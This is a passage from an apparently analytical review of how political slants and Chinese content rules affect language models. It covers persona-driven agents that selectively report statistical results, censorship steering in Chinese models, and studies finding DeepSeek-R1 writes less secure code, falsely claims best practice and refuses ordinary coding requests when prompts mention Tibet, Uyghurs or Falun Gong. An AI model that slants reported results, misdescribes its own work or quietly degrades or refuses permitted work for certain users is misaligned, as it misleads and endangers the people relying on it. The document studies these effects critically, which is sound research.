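Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge copies of itself, which is an obvious weakness, so they had three other models score the same answers. Those models' scores agreed closely on which topics had moved and in which direction, but less on how far. The average shift after training on right-leaning economics answers was −0.14 when scored by GPT-4o and −0.21 when scored by Claude Sonnet 5.

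In a test that needed no judge, models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to 159 questions. The original model chose the left-wing answer 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%. The right-trained model was also less consistent than before: reversing the order of the two answers changed its usual choice on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original and 4% for the left-trained model. A model with weaker preferences will be easier to sway, but a user would still get different advice depending on an irrelevant detail.

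The effect was smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Left-leaning economics answers moved it by +0.09 and right-leaning ones by −0.04, but the balanced set moved it by −0.06. The right-leaning slant therefore can't explain the model's rightward shift on this measure, although the forced-choice test showed a larger shift after right-leaning answers than after balanced ones. Human-written material from think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07 or +0.11, so the effect does not depend on answers written by an AI.

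Mixing the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary helpful answers nearly eliminated the average shift to the right and halved the shift to the left. This is encouraging for developers who add a small amount of one-sided material to a large training set. But Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing can hide misalignment until a question resembles the training data, and it might hide political shifts in the same way.

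### Political personas and the evaluation of evidence

An identity that affects how a model evaluates evidence could harm technical work more than one that only changes its opinions. Most studies of this question assign a model a persona in its instructions instead of training it. Prompting is an imperfect substitute for training, since Graham and colleagues found that describing an economist to GPT-4.1 changed its tone more than its underlying politics.

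Without a persona, models do not reliably show the human tendency to favour arguments that suit one's party. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four experiments on this tendency with ten models and found only weak or inconsistent agreement with the human results. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally rejected social media messages containing persuasion techniques, but left- and right-wing personas made their endorsements more polarized.

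The most direct test is *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), which gave AI agents one of two opposing beliefs and told them to analyse a real scientific dataset rigorously. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects on support, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

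The agents diverged gradually, and their first ten models gave nearly identical results. After finding a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either step is defensible. The agents then tended to report results that suited their assigned beliefs. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the reported analyses, with no significant difference between opposing personas. Human experts, by majority vote, passed 78% of a sample. The agents could still do statistics, but readers could not rely on their choice of which results to report.

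Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs had a weaker effect than Miao and colleagues did. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three other questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. Telling them to look for support for the hypothesis changed their conclusions much more and made the analyses worse. An AI auditor rejected 53% to 57% of those analyses, compared with 21% to 23% when agents had a neutral instruction or only a prior belief. Miao and colleagues may have found a stronger effect because their topics were more ideological, or because they gave each agent 100 models to choose from.

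*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested how personas respond to balanced information. The study gave models the profiles of 526 American voters who had read and discussed policy briefings in 2019. On a 0–10 scale, the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile to the opposing party, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. When the personas read articles on pasta, gardening and chess instead, they became 0.75 points less hostile. Those articles contain no evidence about political opponents, so these changes are unlikely to reflect careful reading.

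The assigned beliefs and identities in these studies all concerned the subject of the evidence. A test of spillover would give an anti-immigration agent data on something unrelated, such as coffee and health, and compare its work with that of an agent with no persona. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tried something similar with a range of personas, including supporters of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. A model told to answer as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on reasoning tests than one answering as an able-bodied person, even though disability was irrelevant to most of the questions. Models have improved greatly since then, and a stereotype about disability may affect reasoning in ways that a political stereotype does not.

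## Chinese language models under state content rules

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the political slant themselves and added it to a finished model. Chinese developers must follow their government's political line in every chatbot they offer to the Chinese public. They also build some of the world's best models for programming and mathematics, so their work is the largest real-world test of whether a political constraint harms performance on tasks unrelated to politics.

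### What the rules require

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image", spreads "fake and harmful information", or contains violence or obscenity.

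The same article requires developers to make their models' output more accurate, and Article 7 calls for true and objective training data. The Measures do not specify what a developer should do when an accurate statement harms the nation's image.

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but exempt companies and universities that develop models without offering them to that public. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a chatbot produces illegal content, its developer must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the incident. The rules therefore affect a model's weights as well as the filters around it.

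The 2023 rules still applied in September 2026, when Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training data and output. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) had published a draft revision of its broader internet rules. The draft would require staff of internet services to be professionally competent and keep to the correct political direction, which would be a mild form of loyalty selection.

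The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set out the detailed tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025. Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process. Eight of the 31 risks it lists concern socialist values, and the rest concern matters such as discrimination, copyright and privacy.

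| What the developer checks | Size of the check | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% prohibited content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
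| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | At least 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The data rules could remove useful technical text. If 6% of a website's pages contain prohibited content, the developer must leave out the whole site, including pages about engineering or medicine. The standard also covers examples that people label to teach a model specific tasks. The developer must relabel a batch if a spot check finds an inaccurate example, and discard it if the check finds prohibited content. How much useful text developers lose this way is unknown. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that a modest loss might not matter much.

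The checks also let some prohibited text through. A training set of a billion documents would still pass the software check if 20 million of them contained prohibited content. A model could therefore learn from approved data that the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The must-answer questions cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer could not pass by training a model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to answer many of these questions without producing prohibited content. This gives the developer a reason to use narrative steering, which means answering in an approved framing instead of refusing.

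### Knowledge beneath a learned policy

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how this constraint works inside nine small, openly published models, eight of them Chinese. He began with a linear probe, the kind of tool Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used to measure belief. The probe used a model's internal activity to distinguish 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 similar but harmless ones.

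The probe made no mistakes, but this result is meaningless. Each question produced thousands of numbers, and with only 48 questions a probe can almost always find some combination that separates any two groups. It also separated groups that Frank had labelled at random.

In a fairer test, the probe was trained on five sensitive topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tried on a sixth. It was right 94% to 100% of the time in eight models. In a similar test, probes trained on random labels were right about half the time. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as something that different topics share. But the probe scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so this representation does not come from Chinese rules and is not evidence of censorship.

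The models differed in how they answered. Two people reviewed four models' answers to sensitive questions in Chinese and sorted them into categories that could overlap.

| Model | Official framing | Accurate | Factual errors | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 0% |
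| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Frank describes this as a learned policy that training adds after a model has acquired its knowledge. Once the model represents a question as sensitive, the policy determines whether the model answers plainly, refuses or gives the official account.

Frank suppressed the internal signal of political sensitivity in four models to find out whether the facts were still there. A small Qwen3 model then got facts wrong, for example replacing the Tiananmen protests with the attack on Pearl Harbor. It named the wrong event in 39% of its answers and the wrong date in another 20%, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge was entangled with its censorship. However, about a fifth of the answers were incoherent, so the experiment may also have damaged the model more generally.

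The other three models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Microsoft, never substituted another event. Frank takes this as evidence that they retained the facts despite the policy, but the numbers are small. Across the three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Microsoft is not a Chinese developer, and Zhipu's model was already mostly accurate. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models retained the facts than that a policy had been hiding them.

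Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, provides clearer evidence. In English, it gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The same weights produced both sets of responses, so the model still contained the facts.

If the Chinese models still represent the facts they suppress, errors are less likely to spread to related calculations the way they did from the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted. A calculation that uses a suppressed fact may still come out right, at least when the question does not trigger the policy.

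But it could make broader misbehaviour more likely, as it seemed to in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' instructed models. A model that gives the official account of 1989 in Chinese and an accurate one in English resembles those models. Frank did not test whether such a model is also less honest about unrelated matters.

The experiments on refusing harmful requests may not settle the matter either, because training a model to refuse bomb-making requests may have different side effects from political training. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the internal signal for political sensitivity was almost unrelated to the one for harmful requests. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the two overlapped strongly or weakly, depending on which political questions he used.

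### From refusal to steering

Counting refusals is a common but potentially misleading way to audit models for censorship. Frank shows this by comparing small Qwen models from different generations on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. A Google model rated each answer that wasn't a refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official narrative).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average steering score |
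|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Between the last two generations of Alibaba's models, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while steering reached the top of the scale. An auditor who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models. The technical standard took effect between the two releases, and its limit on refusals would encourage such a change, but there is no direct evidence that it caused this one.

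The trend is less certain than the final scores. Refusals rose before they fell, the whole change amounts to three or four questions, and steering was already high in 2024. The scores also come from an AI judge, which labelled 43 of a separate set of 96 answers as politically evasive, while a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Frank calls the result a suggestive trend.

Frank's comparison with similar events in Western countries tests more directly for spillover. He paired Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. All the models, including those with the highest steering scores on China, scored about 1 on the Western questions. The slant therefore appears limited to the protected subjects. If training on official narratives had made the models generally one-sided about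 state violence, they should have scored higher on the Western questions too.

Larger models show the constraint too. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether models would help spread foreign state propaganda. As a control, they asked the models to write English social media posts promoting 50 harmless facts, such as France having hosted the 2024 Olympics. They did the same with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. They counted a model as complying only if its post kept the claim at full strength, not if it refused or watered the claim down.

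| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

OpenAI's model also complied less often with the critical claims, so general caution about sensitive subjects can explain part of the drop, but it cannot easily explain DeepSeek V4 Flash's drop of 78 percentage points. A filter outside the model caused some of Kimi K3's drop by blocking 55 of the 200 requests about China. Kimi K3 complied with about a third of the other 145, still far below 88%.

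GLM 5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can publish a capable model with little trace of ideological constraint, at least in English. The law may allow this because the Interim Measures apply to services for the mainland public, and a developer can apply stricter filters or further training to those services only. We therefore cannot assume that every Chinese model carries the same constraint in its weights.

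Writing a post about Tiananmen is work on the contested topic, so none of these failures is spillover into technical work. They do show that the constraint is strong in some models, so those models' performance on technical work can help show whether spillover occurs.

### Censored text in Western training data

Western developers do not have to follow Chinese content rules, but they train their models on text from countries where the state controls the media. Quelle and colleagues cite *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* study that traced this influence through training data. In the study, models rated governments more favourably when users asked in the national language of a country with tighter media control.

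Governments can also add text deliberately. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some researchers suspect it did so partly to influence AI training data.

Frank screened 46 models from many developers by comparing how they handled sensitive questions about China and matching questions about Western events. Among the 38 models with usable results, Amazon's Nova surprisingly had one of the largest gaps, at 38 percentage points. Inherited censorship may explain this gap. Frank suggests Nova's training data as a possible cause, but he has not tested this.

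His screen also shows that small samples can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 points with eight questions of each kind, but a gap of 9 points with 32 of each.

A developer who trains on censored text may not know that anything is missing. The measured effect concerns opinions about governments, which is close to the contested topic. But the effect means that comparing Chinese and American models is not the same as comparing censored and uncensored systems. American models also have their own limits, and Claude Opus 5 complied with only 70% of the harmless requests in the social media test.

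### A gap of three months

The best Chinese models are not far behind the leading models, though we would expect them to be if political rules did serious damage to technical ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each model with published weights, he looked up when a publicly available closed model, whose weights are secret, first reached the same score.

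On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Moonshot was ahead of Amazon even though only Moonshot was working under state content rules.

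The gap had also been shrinking. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. The other 29 days of its December lag accrued after that date. The technical standard took effect between the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 and did not visibly slow Chinese developers. However, the standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, so developers may already have been applying similar tests.

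Other measures of the gap give broadly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its general index when it launched in October. Three leading American models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

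Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a test of programming tasks unrelated to Chinese politics, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, according to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

Public benchmarks may somewhat overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, which makes the scores less reliable. The comparison covers open models as a group, so it does not show that Chinese developers do this more than others.

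### Chips, distillation and the missing twin

The gap has several causes. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and She Zongming also describes them as short of money. Both disadvantages should make their models worse regardless of the content rules. If the gap is still only three months, the rules may do little or no harm to the models' performance.

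Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could hide damage that the content rules do to Chinese models. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. A model trained on answers from an American model gains some of the ability of a system that never had to follow Chinese rules, and this could make up for ability lost to the rules.

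As a rough calculation, suppose these effects simply add up, in days of delay:

gap = cost of the rules + cost of fewer chips − benefit of distillation

If the chip shortage delays Chinese models by 120 days and distillation speeds them up by 60, a gap of 93 days means the content rules add 33 days. If distillation speeds them up by 150 days instead, the rules add 123. The figures for chips and distillation are invented, and we cannot tell from the gap alone which case is closer to the truth.

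In 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers then went about two months without a major release. Some people took the gap as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. She Zongming argued that the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October proved them wrong. Moonshot had earlier attributed the success of Kimi K3 to its own innovations in model design. The new release counts against the view that distillation explains everything, but Moonshot could have used outputs collected earlier, and the defences may not have worked perfectly.

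A much better test would compare a Chinese model with one trained on the same chips with the same methods, but without the political filtering and training. Chinese law appears to permit this, because the Interim Measures exempt research models that a company does not offer to the mainland public. But no published comparison of this kind is available. Removing the constraint from a finished model would be a weaker test, because the removal could change the model's abilities, as it apparently did in the small Qwen3 model.

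Comparing Chinese developers with one another avoids some of these problems, since they face the same laws and similar limits on chips. If political training made models worse, the less constrained models should tend to be better. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was far less constrained in English than Moonshot's Kimi K3, yet Moonshot had the leading open model in December. This comparison covers only two companies, and their staff and budgets differ. Some of Kimi K3's constraint also came from a filter outside its weights.

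The evidence makes a large loss of general technical ability unlikely, because Chinese developers would have to be offsetting it through distillation or better engineering while also working with fewer chips. A small loss could easily go unnoticed, since a delay of a few weeks is well within the uncertainty of these estimates.

Benchmarks are much worse at detecting a loss of dependability. If one test question in a thousand mentioned a sensitive subject and a model got every such question wrong, its score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A model could therefore rank near the top of every benchmark and still be unreliable in particular contexts. One experiment reported this kind of unreliability in DeepSeek-R1's code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

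## DeepSeek-R1's code when the prompt mentions Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. Although the prompts mentioned these topics, the tasks had little to do with them. Storing a password safely, for example, doesn't require an opinion on Tibet. This makes the study the most direct report of spillover into unrelated tasks in a widely used model.

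Insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it. The flaw is a failure of dependability because a customer who only checks that the program runs will not notice it.

### CrowdStrike's test

CrowdStrike used 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. Before each task, the model received a standing instruction describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with no added phrase, which gave 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in total. It used the published weights directly, so DeepSeek's external filters could not affect the results.

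A second language model graded the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the grader correctly judged whether they were vulnerable 91% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference, but errors that depend on the phrase in the prompt could create a false one, for instance if the grader judged the same flaw more harshly in code for a power plant. CrowdStrike does not say whether the grader saw the phrases.

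When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate for a Western open model was similar, at 16%, according to *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025, Lawfare). When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it does not publish the rate for each phrase.

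In one example, the prompt asked for PHP code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1's program contained secret values written directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and was not valid PHP, yet R1 said it followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, R1 produced a secure program. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because R1's answers to the same prompt vary.

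In a follow-up, CrowdStrike combined several sensitive phrases in a request for a website for Uyghurs. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an admin page, but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the admin page and see users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. CrowdStrike writes that the flaws in a football fan club's website were much less severe, but gives no figures.

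R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. In its chain of thought, R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, decided to concentrate on the technical work and set out a detailed plan, but then gave a one-sentence refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike had no filter in place, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are much stronger evidence than the change in code quality, because chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference in refusal rates.

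### Could the gap be chance?

In 250 answers, a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs and a rate of 19% means about 48. The best-known result therefore rests on some 20 additional bad answers. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 3% of the time.

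That would meet the usual 5% standard if CrowdStrike had tested a single phrase, but it had 120 configurations to compare with the plain one. About six would meet that standard by chance, roughly three with worse code and three with better. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, the rate for a phrase would have to reach about 33%. The comparisons also share 250 baseline answers. If R1 happened to do unusually well on those, every phrase would look harmful.

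This calculation may be too pessimistic, because R1 did the same 50 tasks in every configuration. Some tasks are much harder than others, and comparing each task with itself removes that variation. Suppose R1's code is vulnerable 5% of the time on 40 easy tasks and 75% of the time on ten hard ones, which averages 19%. The variance of the overall rate is then about half what the formula assumes. If the same were true of the Tibet answers, the gap would be about 3.1 standard errors. But four tasks that went from always secure to always vulnerable would be enough to produce the 20 additional bad answers, and that would be little evidence about R1's programming in general.

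CrowdStrike probably already has the data to settle this part of the dispute. Its list of phrases fits a grid of 12 kinds of customer and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, plus 13 named organizations (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). Each place or group would then appear in 3,000 answers, which would reduce the standard error to about one point. An eight-point gap between all the Tibet answers and all those with no place or group would be unmistakable. Pooling the answers by place or group would also leave eight comparisons instead of 120.

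Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most striking results. He noted that it gave a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet, and assumed the missing rates were less bad. CrowdStrike also sells security software, and its article ends by inviting readers to try it. These are good reasons to ask for the full results, but they do not show that the published result is wrong.

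Some of the missing figures had come out earlier, in September 2025, when CrowdStrike gave results to the *Washington Post* and other outlets repeated them. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, by midian182 on TechSpot, reported a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when no place or group was named. Tom's Hardware reported a rate of 42.1% when the customer was the militant group Islamic State.

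| Customer in the instruction | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Islamic State project | 42.1% |

If these figures come from comparable runs, the fairest baseline for Tibet is 22.8%. Against that baseline, adding Tibet to the phrase raised the rate by only 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

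The Islamic State result is harder to dismiss as chance. R1 refused 61% of those requests, so CrowdStrike may have graded only about 98 programs, but even then the gap from 22.8% would be over three standard errors. However, developers everywhere, not just in China, have reason to train their models not to help Islamic State.

### A failed replication

Two researchers in a training programme for AI safety tried to reproduce the effect and could not. Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describe four approaches:

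- They followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its prominent phrases and a control, running 20 tasks five times each. An AI judge graded the answers from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the grades with a yes-or-no question suited to each task, such as whether an attacker could insert database commands through a search box.
- They tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general, using published problems and some of their own.
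- They ran the two phrases and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that Meta and CrowdStrike created. A program that scans code for known flaws did the grading, so no AI judge was involved.

None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference, and R1 solved the general programming problems normally. In one series, Kroiz and Singh told R1 that the customer was a Falun Gong company that wanted to promote its ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. R1 started refusing only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is hard to reconcile with the 45% refusal rate that CrowdStrike reported.

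The first approach used too few samples to provide much evidence. With 100 answers per phrase, a gap of 8.2 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. Even if the true effect were as large as CrowdStrike reported, a test of this size would produce a significant result less than a third of the time. If Kroiz and Singh ran all 282 samples with each phrase, the last approach had a roughly 64% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it could still have missed a real one.

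The baseline was also much higher. In one test, the judge rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a sensitive phrase, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's results. A rate that high leaves little room for a phrase to increase it. A reader of the post first suspected that the scanner was reporting false positives, but after reading the answers agreed that the code was insecure.

A rate this high is not unusual when researchers design tasks around a particular flaw. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four leading models on 200 such tasks. Their answers were correct 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% were both correct and free of the flaw. The difference between 19% and 85% therefore probably reflects the choice of tasks and how strictly the judge graded. That difference is also eight times the effect both teams were looking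 for, so small differences in method could easily hide or mimic the effect.

Kroiz and Singh cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that they themselves had no background in security. The results may also depend on where the model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. A team that used a hosted copy like Amazon's might therefore have tested a model with much weaker political behaviour than the one CrowdStrike tested.

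### Tests of newer models

In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen ran a larger comparison, *What's in America's Code?*, covering four Chinese models and one American one. It concentrated on a different phrase, which told the model that its code was for the US government. The vulnerability score rose by 130% in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% in MiniMax M2.5 and 5% in DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% in Claude Opus 4.6.

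The effect was therefore close to zero for DeepSeek's newer model. This result does not contradict CrowdStrike's, because working for the American government is not a contested topic in the way that Tibetan independence is. The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists phrases about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong among the 27 that Booz Allen tested, along with harmless controls such as a local restaurant, but it gives no code scores for any of these.

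The 130% figure also needs caution. Because the models refused so often, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. Five models, eight tasks and 27 phrases make 1,080 combinations, so there was on average less than one scored run for each. Booz Allen repeated the key tests up to 15 times but reports no margins of error. It also states that every Chinese model refused every request involving China and accepted the same request about Russia, but in its own chart no model's average refusal rate on the China requests was above 80%.

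The refusals appear to persist in newer models. When asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organization, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote in its chain of thought that China bans the group and that it was better to decline. This supports the 45% refusal figure for R1 more than the claim about insecure code.

Hirundo, a company that sells modifications of AI models, came closest to testing the cause. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service for storing users' private secrets, changing only the customer. Hirundo then ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits, which avoids the uncertainty of having an AI judge the code.

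*中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. Luria reports that a flaw that let any user read everyone else's secrets was 28% more likely in programs for a Hong Kong democracy group. Asking for secure code did not help the American contractor. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. The altered model produced working programs as often as the original on ten other programming tasks.

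Unlike the other studies, this comparison changes the constraint itself, but its samples are small. With 190 programs for each customer, the 11-point gap between the two contractors is about 2.3 standard errors, much like CrowdStrike's result. Even if the altered model had no gap at all, the drop from 11 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors. All the programs came from a single task. As of November 1, 2026, nobody outside the company appeared to have repeated the experiment, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) on anoni.net.

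### Explaining a real effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate names like Falun Gong with bad things, so that these names now trigger bad behaviour in general, including insecure code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues' fishing-trip experiment shows that a model can misbehave mainly in contexts that resemble its training data. But they had trained that model on poisonous recipes, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek's political training included anything comparable.

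Outside experts disagreed about the similar claims made about newer models. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher, told Fox News that Booz Allen's study seemed credible and that the effect was probably an unintended result of political fine-tuning, though "probably not that large in practice". Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that the evidence was insufficient to verify the causal claims. He also found the prompts unnatural because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant who their employer was. Heim in effect answered this objection by saying that AI agents now read whole collections of code, where a licence notice may name the owner.

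The Islamic State figure fits the idea of negative associations better than any other result in the data. It also suggests that ordinary safety training could produce these associations without any political rules. If so, R1 would write worse code for any group its developer had taught it to avoid, and the Chinese content rules would matter only because they add more such groups.

A simpler possibility is that any unusual customer changes the code. Tibet is remote as well as politically sensitive, and a model might write a more basic program for a place it associates with small organizations. CrowdStrike's list has no obscure but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan, so it cannot separate the two effects. The trace for Falun Gong suggests another possibility, that a model may reason less about security when it uses part of its reasoning to decide whether to help. The constraint would then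 make the code less secure without any hostility towards the customer.

Chance remains a good explanation for the Tibet figure alone, but it is less convincing for the results as a whole, because CrowdStrike reports that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed similar and often stronger biases. CrowdStrike gives no numbers for that model.

For a decisive experiment, researchers would choose the phrases and the main comparison in advance. They would pair each contested phrase with a similar uncontested one, such as Tibet with Bhutan, and test the programs with working attacks. They would need about 550 independent answers per phrase for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and about 2,000 for a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%.

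Researchers would also have to vary the constraint while keeping the prompts the same. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature in the internal activity of a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model that affects how closely their answers follow the Chinese government's positions. Researchers could turn this feature down and rerun the coding tasks, with an equally strong change to an unrelated feature as a control. If only the first change removed the gap in code security between prompts mentioning Tibet and prompts mentioning Bhutan, the political training would be the likely cause. If the original model's code was as insecure when the prompt mentioned Bhutan as when it mentioned Tibet, politics would probably have little to do with it.

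## Political instructions in Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok

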